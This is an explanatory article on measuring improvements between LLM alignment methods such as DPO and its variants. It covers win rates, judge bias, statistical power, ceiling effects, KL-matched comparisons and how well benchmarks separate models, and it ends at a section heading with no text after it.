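# Metrics that show real improvements in LLM alignment evaluation

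## How alignment methods are compared

An alignment method is a training procedure meant to make a language model's answers match what people want. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and afterward it may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, and researchers keep proposing new ways to do so. To compare these methods, researchers mostly report either a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one model's answers to another's, or an average score, which is the mean of the grades a judge gives to answers one at a time. Either number can fail to reflect a real improvement or suggest one that does not exist.

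### What the methods do

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Developers collect prompts paired with such answers and adjust the model until it assigns those answers a higher probability. The data doesn't show which of two acceptable answers people prefer. Further training usually starts from the fine-tuned model, which researchers then call the reference model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds the missing comparisons. As Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, describe it, the reference model writes two answers to each prompt and people mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns from those choices to give every answer a number, higher for answers people would pick. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

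r(y) − β · [log P(y) − log P₀(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, P(y) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and P₀(y) is the reference model's probability for it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference. Without the penalty, the model tends to learn to give odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation: at the best solution of the RLHF objective, one can write the reward in terms of P and P₀ alone, so the pairs can train the language model directly. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO computes a margin

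m = β · [log(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻))]

and pushes it up by minimising −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In words, the preferred answer should gain probability on the rejected one, relative to where the reference model had them. DPO now has a crowd of variants. SimPO, for example, does without the reference model, and KTO needs only "good" or "bad" labels instead of pairs.

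This training doesn't produce outputs that can be marked against an answer key. For example, one prompt in a benchmark described below asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and there are many good ways to write one. Chen and colleagues call the evaluation of alignment "both under-specified and multi-dimensional" and point out that multiple-choice knowledge tests, which do have answer keys, largely fail to capture helpfulness or harmlessness.

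Researchers rely on a judge to compare alignment methods because they can't simply check whether training reached its own goal. Chen and colleagues measured how often preference-tuned models assign a higher probability to the preferred answer of a pair, and most did so on fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. This measure and win rate rose together while a model stayed close to its reference model, but moved in opposite directions once the model had drifted far enough.

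### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a team has trained model A with DPO and model B with a new variant. The team has both models answer the same fixed list of prompts. Models choose their words partly at random, so a second run would give somewhat different answers. A judge, more often another language model than a person, reads each prompt with the two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The team then adds up the verdicts.

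The order of the two answers can change an LLM judge's verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Their remedy was to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times.

Comparing ten methods directly with one another requires 45 pairings. Researchers usually avoid this by comparing each method with one fixed model, the anchor, and then comparing the win rates. Alternatively, the judge can grade each answer alone. Zheng and colleagues warn that single grades may miss subtle differences between two models and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

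The formulas are short. For n prompts,

win rate of A over B = 100 × (wins + ½ × ties) / n

average score of A = (sum of A's grades) / n

Here are ten invented prompts with grades from 1 to 10. For simplicity, the response with the higher grade wins each pairwise comparison. In practice, a judge gives grades and pairwise verdicts separately, and they can differ.

| Prompt | Grade of A | Grade of B | Verdict for A |
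|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | win |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | win |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | win |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | win |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | win |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | win |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | tie |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | tie |
| 9 | 2 | 8 | loss |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | loss |

A's win rate is 100 × (6 + 1)/10 = 70%. A's average score is 67/10 = 6.7, and B's is 72/10 = 7.2. So on the same ten prompts, A is better by win rate and B is better by average score. The two results differ because A is slightly better on most prompts but terrible on two. Win rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one, while two very low scores can pull a model's average below that of a model that is usually slightly worse.

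When many models have met in many pairings, researchers often convert the verdicts into ratings. The Bradley-Terry model gives each model a strength, and the probability that A wins depends only on the gap d between the two strengths:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the same σ as in DPO, because DPO assumes that human preferences between answers follow the same rule. Elo ratings, which come from chess, stretch the scale so that for a rating gap D

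probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two models with equal Elo ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%. A lead of 20 points raises the expected win rate to about 53%, a lead of 100 points to 64% and a lead of 400 points to 91%. A's 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. Giving each model a single strength implies that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Raheja and Pochhi note that human preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

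### The three usual benchmarks

Papers on alignment methods rely on three existing evaluations. AlpacaEval uses instructions that represent what people typed into an early chatbot demo (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) built Arena-Hard by filtering 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Zheng and colleagues created MT-Bench with questions they wrote by hand.

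| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions | 500 difficult prompts | 80 two-turn questions in eight categories |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Anchor or scale | GPT-4 Turbo as anchor | GPT-4-0314 as anchor | grades up to 10, no anchor |
| Each judgment | probability that the model's answer is the better one | five-point preference, in both orders | one grade per turn |
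| Result | win rate | win rate, through Bradley-Terry | mean of 160 grades |

AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. All three benchmarks measure how much a judge likes a model's answers. Zheng and colleagues say their work emphasises helpfulness and largely neglects safety, so a gain on MT-Bench is not evidence that a model has become safer.

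All three benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024, and alignment papers still use them. In March, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) described all three as its benchmarks. In April, *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) used AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. In May, *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) used all three, partly for consistency with existing work. In July, *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) used AlpacaEval 2, while *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) used 805 AlpacaEval-style instructions and compared outputs with those of text-davinci-003, a much older baseline. This month, Li and Xu (2026) used all three in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, and Qu, Han and colleagues (2026)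 used AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench in *LSC-DPO*. All seven papers use AlpacaEval or something modelled on it, though they are not a survey of the field.

Two papers can both report "Arena-Hard" and have measured different things, because a benchmark can keep its name when its judge model changes. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results because OpenAI had retired gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that judged the earlier published results. (A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* puts the shutdown at 26 March 2026.) Li and Xu list the same model as the judge for AlpacaEval 2, so the retirement affects that benchmark too. They ran Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with a Llama 3.3 70B judge instead.

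### Missed improvements and false ones

Qu and colleagues report results for three DPO variants applied to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three score 6.9 on MT-Bench, but their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are 19.6%, 19.7% and 22.7%, the highest being for the method the paper proposes. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether that method is better and MT-Bench, with 80 questions and scores given to one decimal place, missed the difference, or whether the methods are equally good and the difference on AlpacaEval 2 is not real.

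Missing a real improvement and reporting a false one are errors that need different fixes. Detecting a missed improvement takes a more sensitive measurement, which can come from more prompts, harder prompts, or more information from each judgment. To check for a false improvement, evaluators need to know how much the result would change on a repeat and whether the judge is rewarding the wrong thing. Making the metric more sensitive doesn't help with false improvements and can make the problem worse, because a sensitive metric also picks up smaller quirks of the judge.

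False improvements come from noise or bias. Noise is the variation in results from one draw of prompts, answers, judgments or training runs to another. Bias is systematic error, such as a judge's tendency to favor long answers, and repeating the measurement does not remove it.

The difference Li and Xu found between their method and SimPO may be noise. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, SimPO led on AlpacaEval 2 by 51.9% to 49.0% (length-controlled). With the Llama judge, their method led by 63.2% to 60.8%. They had seen results vary by about 2.5 points either way in training and evaluation, and concluded that the gap was likely random error. That seems right, although differences in how the two judges score responses could also explain the reversal.

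In the same table, Li and Xu's starting model, before any preference training, had a raw win rate of 25.3% under GPT-4 Turbo and 43.7% under the Llama judge, against the same anchor. Noise cannot explain this gap, so the choices of at least one judge, and maybe both, must be far from what people would choose.

Bias can even reverse the conclusion about whether a method helps. Qu and colleagues ran the models released by SimPO's developers through Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as judge. The SFT model scored 26.4%, and all eight preference-tuned models scored lower. DPO scored 16.3%, and its margin of error was far from overlapping with SFT's. On AlpacaEval 2, however, DPO raised the raw win rate from 3.7% to 17.7% in their own training runs. They concluded that results under the new judge may not be comparable with the old ones, and kept to the two benchmarks on which preference tuning appears to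 help. The newer judge may also be right, and some of the gain may have reflected the older judges' biases. Human judgments of the same answers would help determine whether this is the case.

A language model is a less reliable judge when the models it compares perform similarly. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, slightly more than the experts agreed with one another (81%). But agreement fell to around 70% for models with similar win rates and approached 100% only when the win rates were far apart. Alignment methods applied to the same base model tend to produce similar results, so agreement is probably below 85% when comparing them.

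### Standard error, significance and power

The standard error measures noise as the typical distance between a measured result and the average over endless repeats. Li and Xu report a raw win rate of 56.2% with a standard error of 1.75 points. Two standard errors on each side give the usual 95% confidence interval, roughly 53% to 60%. This interval accounts for chance in which prompts were used, but not for how the result might change if they trained the model again.

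A difference between two methods is statistically significant if equally good methods would rarely show a gap at least that large, conventionally less than 5% of the time. In the invented example, A won six of the eight prompts that were not ties. Two equally good methods would split eight prompts at least that unevenly about 29% of the time, so a 70% win rate on ten prompts is weak evidence. Under the 5% convention, a researcher who tests twenty useless variants should expect about one of them to look significant.

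Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. If a new method truly wins 53% of direct comparisons with an old one, with no ties, a test on 805 prompts would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the team would report no significant difference, and a careless reader would take this to mean that the methods are equally good.

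Statistical significance does not rule out bias, since a judge that reliably favours long answers will produce highly significant results. It is also a poor guide to importance. With 100,000 prompts, a win rate of 51% is more than six standard errors from 50%. This is overwhelming evidence of a difference, but the better method wins only two more prompts in every hundred than it loses.

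## Checking whether the methods differ at all

Before building a better metric to separate two methods that score alike, it helps to find out whether they differ at all. If they don't, someone who tries enough metrics will still find one on which the new method seems better. To check, researchers can train the methods under matched conditions, compare them on tasks of different difficulty, and see whether the same differences recur.

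### Eight methods under matched conditions

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared DPO, SimPO and six related methods in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. All eight learn from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but they differ in their objective, the formula that training minimises.

Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. The team split them into two stages so that all eight methods started from the same fine-tuned model. In a preliminary experiment with an 8-billion-parameter (8B) Llama model, ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.8% in its original form and 24.1% in two stages, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Comparing two-stage DPO with one-stage ORPO would therefore have shown a large lead for DPO that came from the pipeline rather than its objective.

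The team then tuned each method, trying at least six values of the constant β and usually three or four learning rates. For an easy task, a 3B model summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and GPT-4o compared its summaries of 500 posts with the dataset's own. For a harder task, the team trained 3B and 8B models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs that cover general instructions, and tested them on the three usual benchmarks.

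| Method | Type | TL;DR win rate (3B) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (8B) | Arena-Hard (8B) | MT-Bench (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 26.82% | 19.0% | 5.31 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 28.18% | 19.1% | 5.22 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 27.65% | 21.5% | 5.31 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 28.25% | 20.9% | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 23.15% | 17.3% | 5.16 |
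| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 23.21% | 15.1% | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 23.19% | 15.2% | 5.14 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 20.82% | 13.5% | 4.96 |

A pairwise objective depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, while a pointwise objective separately pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down.

Preference training clearly worked on TL;DR, raising the win rate from 35.6% for the fine-tuned starting model to between 90.2% and 92.6% for seven of the eight methods. The TL;DR win rates give no evidence that the type of objective matters. At 8B on UltraFeedback, however, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on all three benchmarks.

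### What grouping adds

On Arena-Hard, DPO, a pairwise method, scored 19.0%, and APO-Zero, a pointwise one, scored 17.3%. Their confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 17 to 21 and 15.5 to 19, so this pair alone is weak evidence of a difference. But in all sixteen pairwise-pointwise comparisons, the pairwise method scored higher. The four pairwise methods averaged 20.1% and the four pointwise methods 15.3%, and averaging evens out some of the luck in each result.

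Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the pattern with a permutation test. If the type of objective made no difference, the label "pairwise" could go to any four of the eight methods. There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to assign it. For each assignment, the gap is the average score of the four labelled methods minus the average of the other four. The p-value is the share of assignments whose gap is at least as large as the real one. At 8B, the real assignment gave the largest gap of all 70 on every metric, so p = 1/70, or about 0.014, which is the smallest value the test can produce with eight methods.

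The 3B results on UltraFeedback were mixed. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise methods led by only 1.4 points and the confidence intervals of individual methods overlapped, yet the test again gave a p-value of 0.014. The p-values were 0.057 for the length-controlled win rate and 0.443 for MT-Bench. Grouping the methods therefore showed signs of a small difference that no single comparison could establish, though not on every metric.

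The p-value is only as trustworthy as the reason for the grouping. Any eight scores can be split into a higher four and a lower four, and a researcher who then looks for a feature shared within each group may well find one. The benchmarks are also not independent confirmations, since they all score the same trained models. The result is more convincing because the same complete separation appeared with another base model, Mistral 7B. It also appeared with a 14B Qwen model on mathematics problems, where answers can be checked without a judge, although the groups overlapped at 7B.

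The team also built a pairwise and a pointwise objective from each of two other scoring formulas. On the 14B mathematics tests, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2% with one formula, and 28.4% and 27.5% with the other. This isolates the effect of the objective type better than comparing finished methods does, but it is evidence about mathematical ability rather than alignment.

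### Why differences appear at intermediate difficulty

The explanation that Gorbatovski and colleagues propose starts from what a pointwise objective asks for. Call the scores of the preferred and rejected answers s⁺ and s⁻. ASFT with β = 1 minimises

−log σ(s⁺) − log σ(−s⁻)

Suppose s⁺ = 3 and s⁻ = 1, so the model already ranks the two answers correctly. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change a pairwise objective, but it raises the ASFT loss at a rate of σ(3) + σ(1) − 1 = 0.95 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.68 per unit added. Training can therefore reduce the ASFT loss by lowering both scores together, which uses some of the model's capacity without making it better at telling the two answers apart.

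Pointwise methods waste some of the model's capacity. This doesn't affect results on an easy task, where the model has capacity to spare, or on a hard task with a small model, which makes too little progress for the waste to matter. Between these extremes, pointwise methods perform worse because they have less capacity left for the harder examples.

The team tested the idea on tiny artificial networks with one to eight hidden units, repeating each setting 1,000 times. When they shifted both scores up for some prompts, a gap between the two types was clear at three units and gone above four. Without that shift, no gap appeared at any size. This supports the mechanism, but a network with three hidden units is far simpler than a language model.

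Part of the pattern may arise because win rates near 0% or 100% leave little room for differences between methods. The 3B models won only 10% to 11% of the time on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and around 91% of the time on TL;DR.

### The ceiling effect in numbers

The standard error of a win rate p on n prompts is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 91% win rate on 500 prompts is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 500) = 0.0128, or about 1.3 points. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 1.8 points if their errors are independent. Two methods must therefore differ by about 3.5 points to reach significance, and by about 5 for the test to have 80% power. Comparing the methods post by post can lower these figures. The top seven methods on TL;DR span 2.4 points, or 12 summaries out of 500, so the win rates in that column can't establish whether the methods differ or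 are equally good.

ASFT is a borderline case. It trails DPO by 4.0 points, about two standard errors, but ORPO by only 3.0. Because ASFT has the lowest of the eight scores, it is also the method most likely to look different by chance.

As a win rate approaches 100%, noise shrinks, but real differences shrink faster. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points at a 50% win rate and 1.3 points at 91%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an improvement worth 35 Elo points raises a win rate from 50% to 55%, which is 1.6 standard errors of the difference. The same improvement raises 91% to about 92.5%, which is only 0.9 standard errors. A team therefore needs about three times as many prompts to detect the same small improvement at 91% as at 50%. Using harder prompts or a stronger comparison model usually costs less than adding that many prompts.

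### Rescaling makes gaps look larger

Because a percentage point seems to be worth more near the top, some researchers convert win rates to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), or to Elo points, which are log-odds multiplied by about 174. The conversion does widen gaps near the ceiling. It widens the error bars as well, as these invented results on 500 prompts show:

| Change in win rate | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in Elo | Standard error in Elo | Gap in standard errors |
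|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 3.2 | 35 | 22 | 1.6 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 1.7 | 130 | 44 | about 3 |

The second change is nearly four times as large as the first in Elo points, but the evidence for it is less than twice as strong. This difference in evidence was already clear from the raw percentages and their standard errors.

On TL;DR, the gap between ORPO and APO-Zero becomes about 55 Elo points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this would mean that APO-Zero wins about 58% of direct comparisons with ORPO, which is a strong prediction to base on 12 summaries. The scale also breaks down near a 100% win rate, where going from 498 wins in 500 to 499 adds about 120 Elo points, and 500 out of 500 has no finite rating.

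Converting can still make sense for comparing how much methods improved from different baselines. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model holds far from 50%, and the standard errors need converting too.

### Unequal tuning can pass for a better method

The ceiling makes methods look more alike than they are, while poor tuning exaggerates their differences. The original versions of ORPO and ASFT have no β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned β, ORPO gained 7.0 points on TL;DR and ASFT gained 43.4. On AlpacaEval 2 at 8B, ORPO gained 3.5 points and ASFT gained 8.3.

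ASFT's final win rate of 87.2% implies a rate of about 44% before that tuning. A team that compared a tuned DPO with the original ASFT would therefore have found a highly significant lead of some 47 points for DPO, but a better β for ASFT would have removed about 43 of those points.

Giving every method the same number of attempts isn't enough either. ASFT did best on TL;DR at β = 0.001, but the team's standard range for it went no lower than 0.05. They tested 0.001 in extra runs added to extend a plot. Across the eight methods, the best β on this task ranged from 0.00003 for Cal-DPO to 0.5 for SimPO and ORPO, so the same β can have quite different effects in different objectives.

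For this reason, a comparison at identical settings can still be unfair. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) presents HyPO, a modified DPO trained with exactly the learning rate and β of an existing DPO recipe, and describes this as a fair one-to-one comparison. The experiment isolates the effect of the modification at those settings, but it doesn't show which method is better when each uses its own best settings.

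Finding those settings takes work. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes over a dense grid of hyperparameters and found that DPO's results depend strongly on the learning rate and β. Validation loss takes little compute to measure, but it poorly predicted which settings would do best on benchmarks. Mahadik recommends tuning for the particular model, dataset and evaluation.

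More tuning also gives a method more chances at a lucky score, so the best of 24 runs will usually overstate its performance more than the best of six. Searches in the main comparison were not perfectly even. On Mistral 7B, SimPO had eight values of β and seven of a second setting, while DPO had six values of β. As a safeguard, the team averaged each method's three best configurations at 8B. Every pairwise average was still above every pointwise one, so the main result does not depend on a few lucky runs. The order within the pairwise group was less stable. ORPO had the highest single score, 28.25%, but its top-three average of 25.67% was the lowest of the four.

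When comparisons are controlled, many claimed improvements on DPO are hard to reproduce. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 DPO variants, each used to train a 1.5B model five times. None was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2% against 49.8%. The study includes school mathematics problems, so these results are at least partly evidence about capability. The significance threshold was strict (0.0026) to allow for the many comparisons. If the ±2.27 points reported for DPO is the typical variation between training runs, a variant would need a lead of around six points to be significantly better. The study is therefore evidence against large improvements, but it could have missed real gains of two or three points.

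### Comparing quality at equal KL divergence

A tuned method's best score leaves out how far training had to move the model to reach it. The usual measure of that distance is KL divergence from the starting model: the average of log P(y) − log P₀(y) over answers that the trained model writes. This is the quantity that RLHF penalises. If a starting model gives two answers half the time each and the trained model gives the first one 90% of the time, the KL divergence is

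0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

and it would be zero if training had changed nothing.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used KL to study what happens when training pursues an imperfect reward. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller ones learned from its choices. As the team optimised answers against the small models, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the curve followed

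score = d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

Two methods with curves of this shape can have the same maximum score and still differ. Suppose method A has a = 2 and b = 0.5, while method B has a = 1 and b = 0.125. Both reach a maximum score of 2, but A reaches it at a KL of 4 and B at a KL of 16. At a KL of 4, B scores 1.5, and by 16, A has fallen back to 0. A team that reported only the best result for each would call the methods equal, although A reaches its maximum with much less change to the model, and the model can change much more under B before the score starts to fall.

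*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much any method can gain from M preference comparisons within a KL budget of K. The gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. This law closely fit the paper's experiments, in which a 70B reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, the amount of data sets the limit, so two good methods trained on the same pairs may level off at about the same height. Any difference between them would show at lower KL, where win rates are also further from the ceiling.

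To compare methods, a team trains each one at several values of β, measures KL and win rate for every run, and draws one curve per method. The curves are comparable only where their KL ranges overlap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) did this on TL;DR for DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β and three model sizes. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell for all three methods. IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same β, so at equal β the two methods are at different distances from the starting model. Many runs with a loose KL constraint peaked after a quarter of the training data, so the final checkpoint is a poor summary of them.

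This check has shown a difference between methods in some cases but not in others. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), online methods, which collect preferences on the model's own new answers during training, generally beat offline ones at the same KL on four datasets, and their peaks were also higher. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new reinforcement learning method with PPO, the standard one. The two had similar final rewards and similar curves of reward against KL. This is better evidence of a tie than similar final rewards alone, although the settings had been tuned earlier for PPO and may have held the new method back.

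However, two methods can reach the same KL with different amounts of optimisation. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, yet reached a higher peak when they plotted the large model's score against the small model's. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to quality, such as in its habitual phrasing, and a small, well-aimed change can affect quality a lot.

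The horizontal axis of a reward-KL plot also needs checking. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) claims higher reward at lower KL for a method called DAR, which limits drift from both the starting model and the current one. The plot uses a blend of these two distances as the KL for DAR, but not for the other methods. The current model is probably closer, so the blend could make DAR's drift from the starting model look smaller than it is.

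For best-of-n, researchers often use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n instead of measuring KL. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula can give a value far above the true KL. If the starting model gives the top-scoring answer 10% of the time, the true KL cannot exceed log 10, about 2.3, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000.

A plot is weaker evidence when its vertical axis shows a reward model's score instead of an independent judgment of quality. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the score from the small reward model used in training but did not measurably raise the large model's score. A plot of the training reward alone would have made the penalty look like an improvement.

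Two methods can tie on both win rate and KL and still differ in something neither metric measures. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing answer pairs for online DPO at random with choosing them by an active method that looks for informative pairs. Win rates were similar. But when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness, with a safety reward model as the judge, accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection, and the drop varied widely between runs. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The advantage was much smaller for the stronger base models, and active selection made each training cycle about 20 times slower. For a team working with a small, fragile model, the loss of accuracy could still be the most important difference between the two methods.

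## Choosing prompts that can separate methods

A prompt that two methods handle equally well adds nothing to the gap between them. Suppose a team compares methods A and B on 500 prompts from ordinary use. On the 400 easy ones, both methods beat the anchor 95% of the time. On the 100 hard ones, A wins 60% of the time and B wins 45%. A's overall win rate is then 88% and B's is 85%, a gap of only 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are independent. On the hard prompts alone, the gap is 15 points, or 2.1 standard errors, so those 100 prompts give stronger evidence than all 500 together. With 500 hard prompts, the same 15-point gap would be 4.8 standard errors.

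### Separability, agreement and the Brier score

Li and colleagues proposed three measures of how well a benchmark tells models apart. Separability with confidence is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The intervals come from bootstrapping: draw as many judgments as the benchmark has, at random and with repeats allowed, recompute every model's score, and do this 100 times. A model's interval covers the middle 95% of its scores. Here are four invented models:

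| Model | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| W | 63% | 60 to 66 |
| X | 58% | 55 to 61 |
| Y | 50% | 47 to 53 |
| Z | 48% | 45 to 51 |

They form six pairs. The intervals of W and X overlap, as do those of Y and Z, so separability is 4/6, or 67%.

Agreement with confidence compares the benchmark with a reference ranking, usually one from human votes. A pair of models scores 1 if both rankings separate them and agree on the order, −1 if both separate them but disagree on the order, and 0 if either ranking fails to separate them. The measure is the average score over all pairs. If human votes separate all six invented pairs and differ from the benchmark only in placing Y above X, agreement is (3 − 1)/6, or 33%.

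The pair-rank Brier score uses the benchmark's confidence in the order of each pair of models, so it needs no cut-off between separated and not separated. For each pair, let p be the share of bootstrap draws in which the first model scores below the second, and let o be 1 if the reference ranking puts the first model lower and 0 if not. The score is the average of (p − o)² over all pairs, so lower is better. A pair ordered with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01 if the order is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A benchmark that gave every pair 50% would score 0.25.

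Li and colleagues applied these measures to 20 models, with the Chatbot Arena ranking of April 2024 as the reference:

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Pair-rank Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |

Arena-Hard separated 166 of the 190 possible pairs among 20 models, while MT-Bench separated 43. These figures are now dated, and they come from models as far apart as Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, which differ much more than models trained from one base model with DPO and its variants.

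Agreement exceeds separability for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which is impossible under the definition above. The team must have averaged agreement over fewer pairs, perhaps leaving out those that human votes could not separate. MT-Bench also has a better Brier score than AlpacaEval 2 despite separating far fewer pairs, probably because a few confident mistakes worsen the score more than many correct but low-confidence predictions do.

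A benchmark can have high separability and still put models in the wrong order. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 3 70B as Arena-Hard's judge, separability fell only from 87.4% to 81.6%, but agreement fell from 90.9% to 65.6%.

### What filtering the prompts gained

To build Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues sorted prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for domain knowledge. They dropped prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics with a low average, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. They compared these 500 prompts with two random sets of the same size from Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard's figures are lower in this comparison than above because the judge saw each pair of answers in only one order.

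| | Arena-Hard | Random set 1 | Random set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 80.5% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| Agreement with confidence | 84.2% | 57.5% | 66.1% |
| Pair-rank Brier score | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.162 |

Random prompts already separated about three-quarters of the pairs. Filtering raised that share by a few points and improved the accuracy of the order much more. One possible reason is that both answers to an easy prompt are acceptable, so the judge decides on length or style. Filtering had a similar effect on 250 prompts from WildChat, another collection of real conversations, raising separability from 75.6% to 86.7% and agreement from 36.4% to 88.6%.

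### Why rank correlation can be high when separability is low

MT-Bench separated fewer than a quarter of the pairs, yet its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 89.9% with the human one. Spearman's correlation uses only positions. If d is the difference between a model's positions in two rankings of n models, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every model is one place off, so the squared rank differences sum to 20 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 120/7,980, or 98.5%. Yet anyone who used the benchmark to choose between the two models in any of those ten pairs would choose the worse one. When the best and worst models are far apart, a ranking can be roughly right even though most of the gaps between neighboring models are too small to trust.

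Separability over all pairs also overstates how well a benchmark distinguishes similar models, because models far apart in the ranking are easy to separate. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tests coding agents, a paired comparison separated 26 of 45 pairs but only 3 of the 9 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark with 39 models, only 15.8% of adjacent pairs had non-overlapping intervals, and ten models tied for first. Adding one very weak model to a comparison would raise separability without changing the prompts. For alignment methods, the useful figure is separability among models trained from the same starting point.

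Separability also depends on the judge. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models respond to 100 dilemmas about personal conflicts, then used each model to judge all the responses. Separability ranged from 25.3% to 73.7% across judges, even though the prompts and responses were the same. A majority vote of all 20 judges also gave 73.7%, while counting every vote separately gave 90.5%. At least some of the increase to 90.5% probably comes from treating 20 verdicts on the same two responses as independent evidence, which narrows the intervals without adding any prompts.

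### Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference

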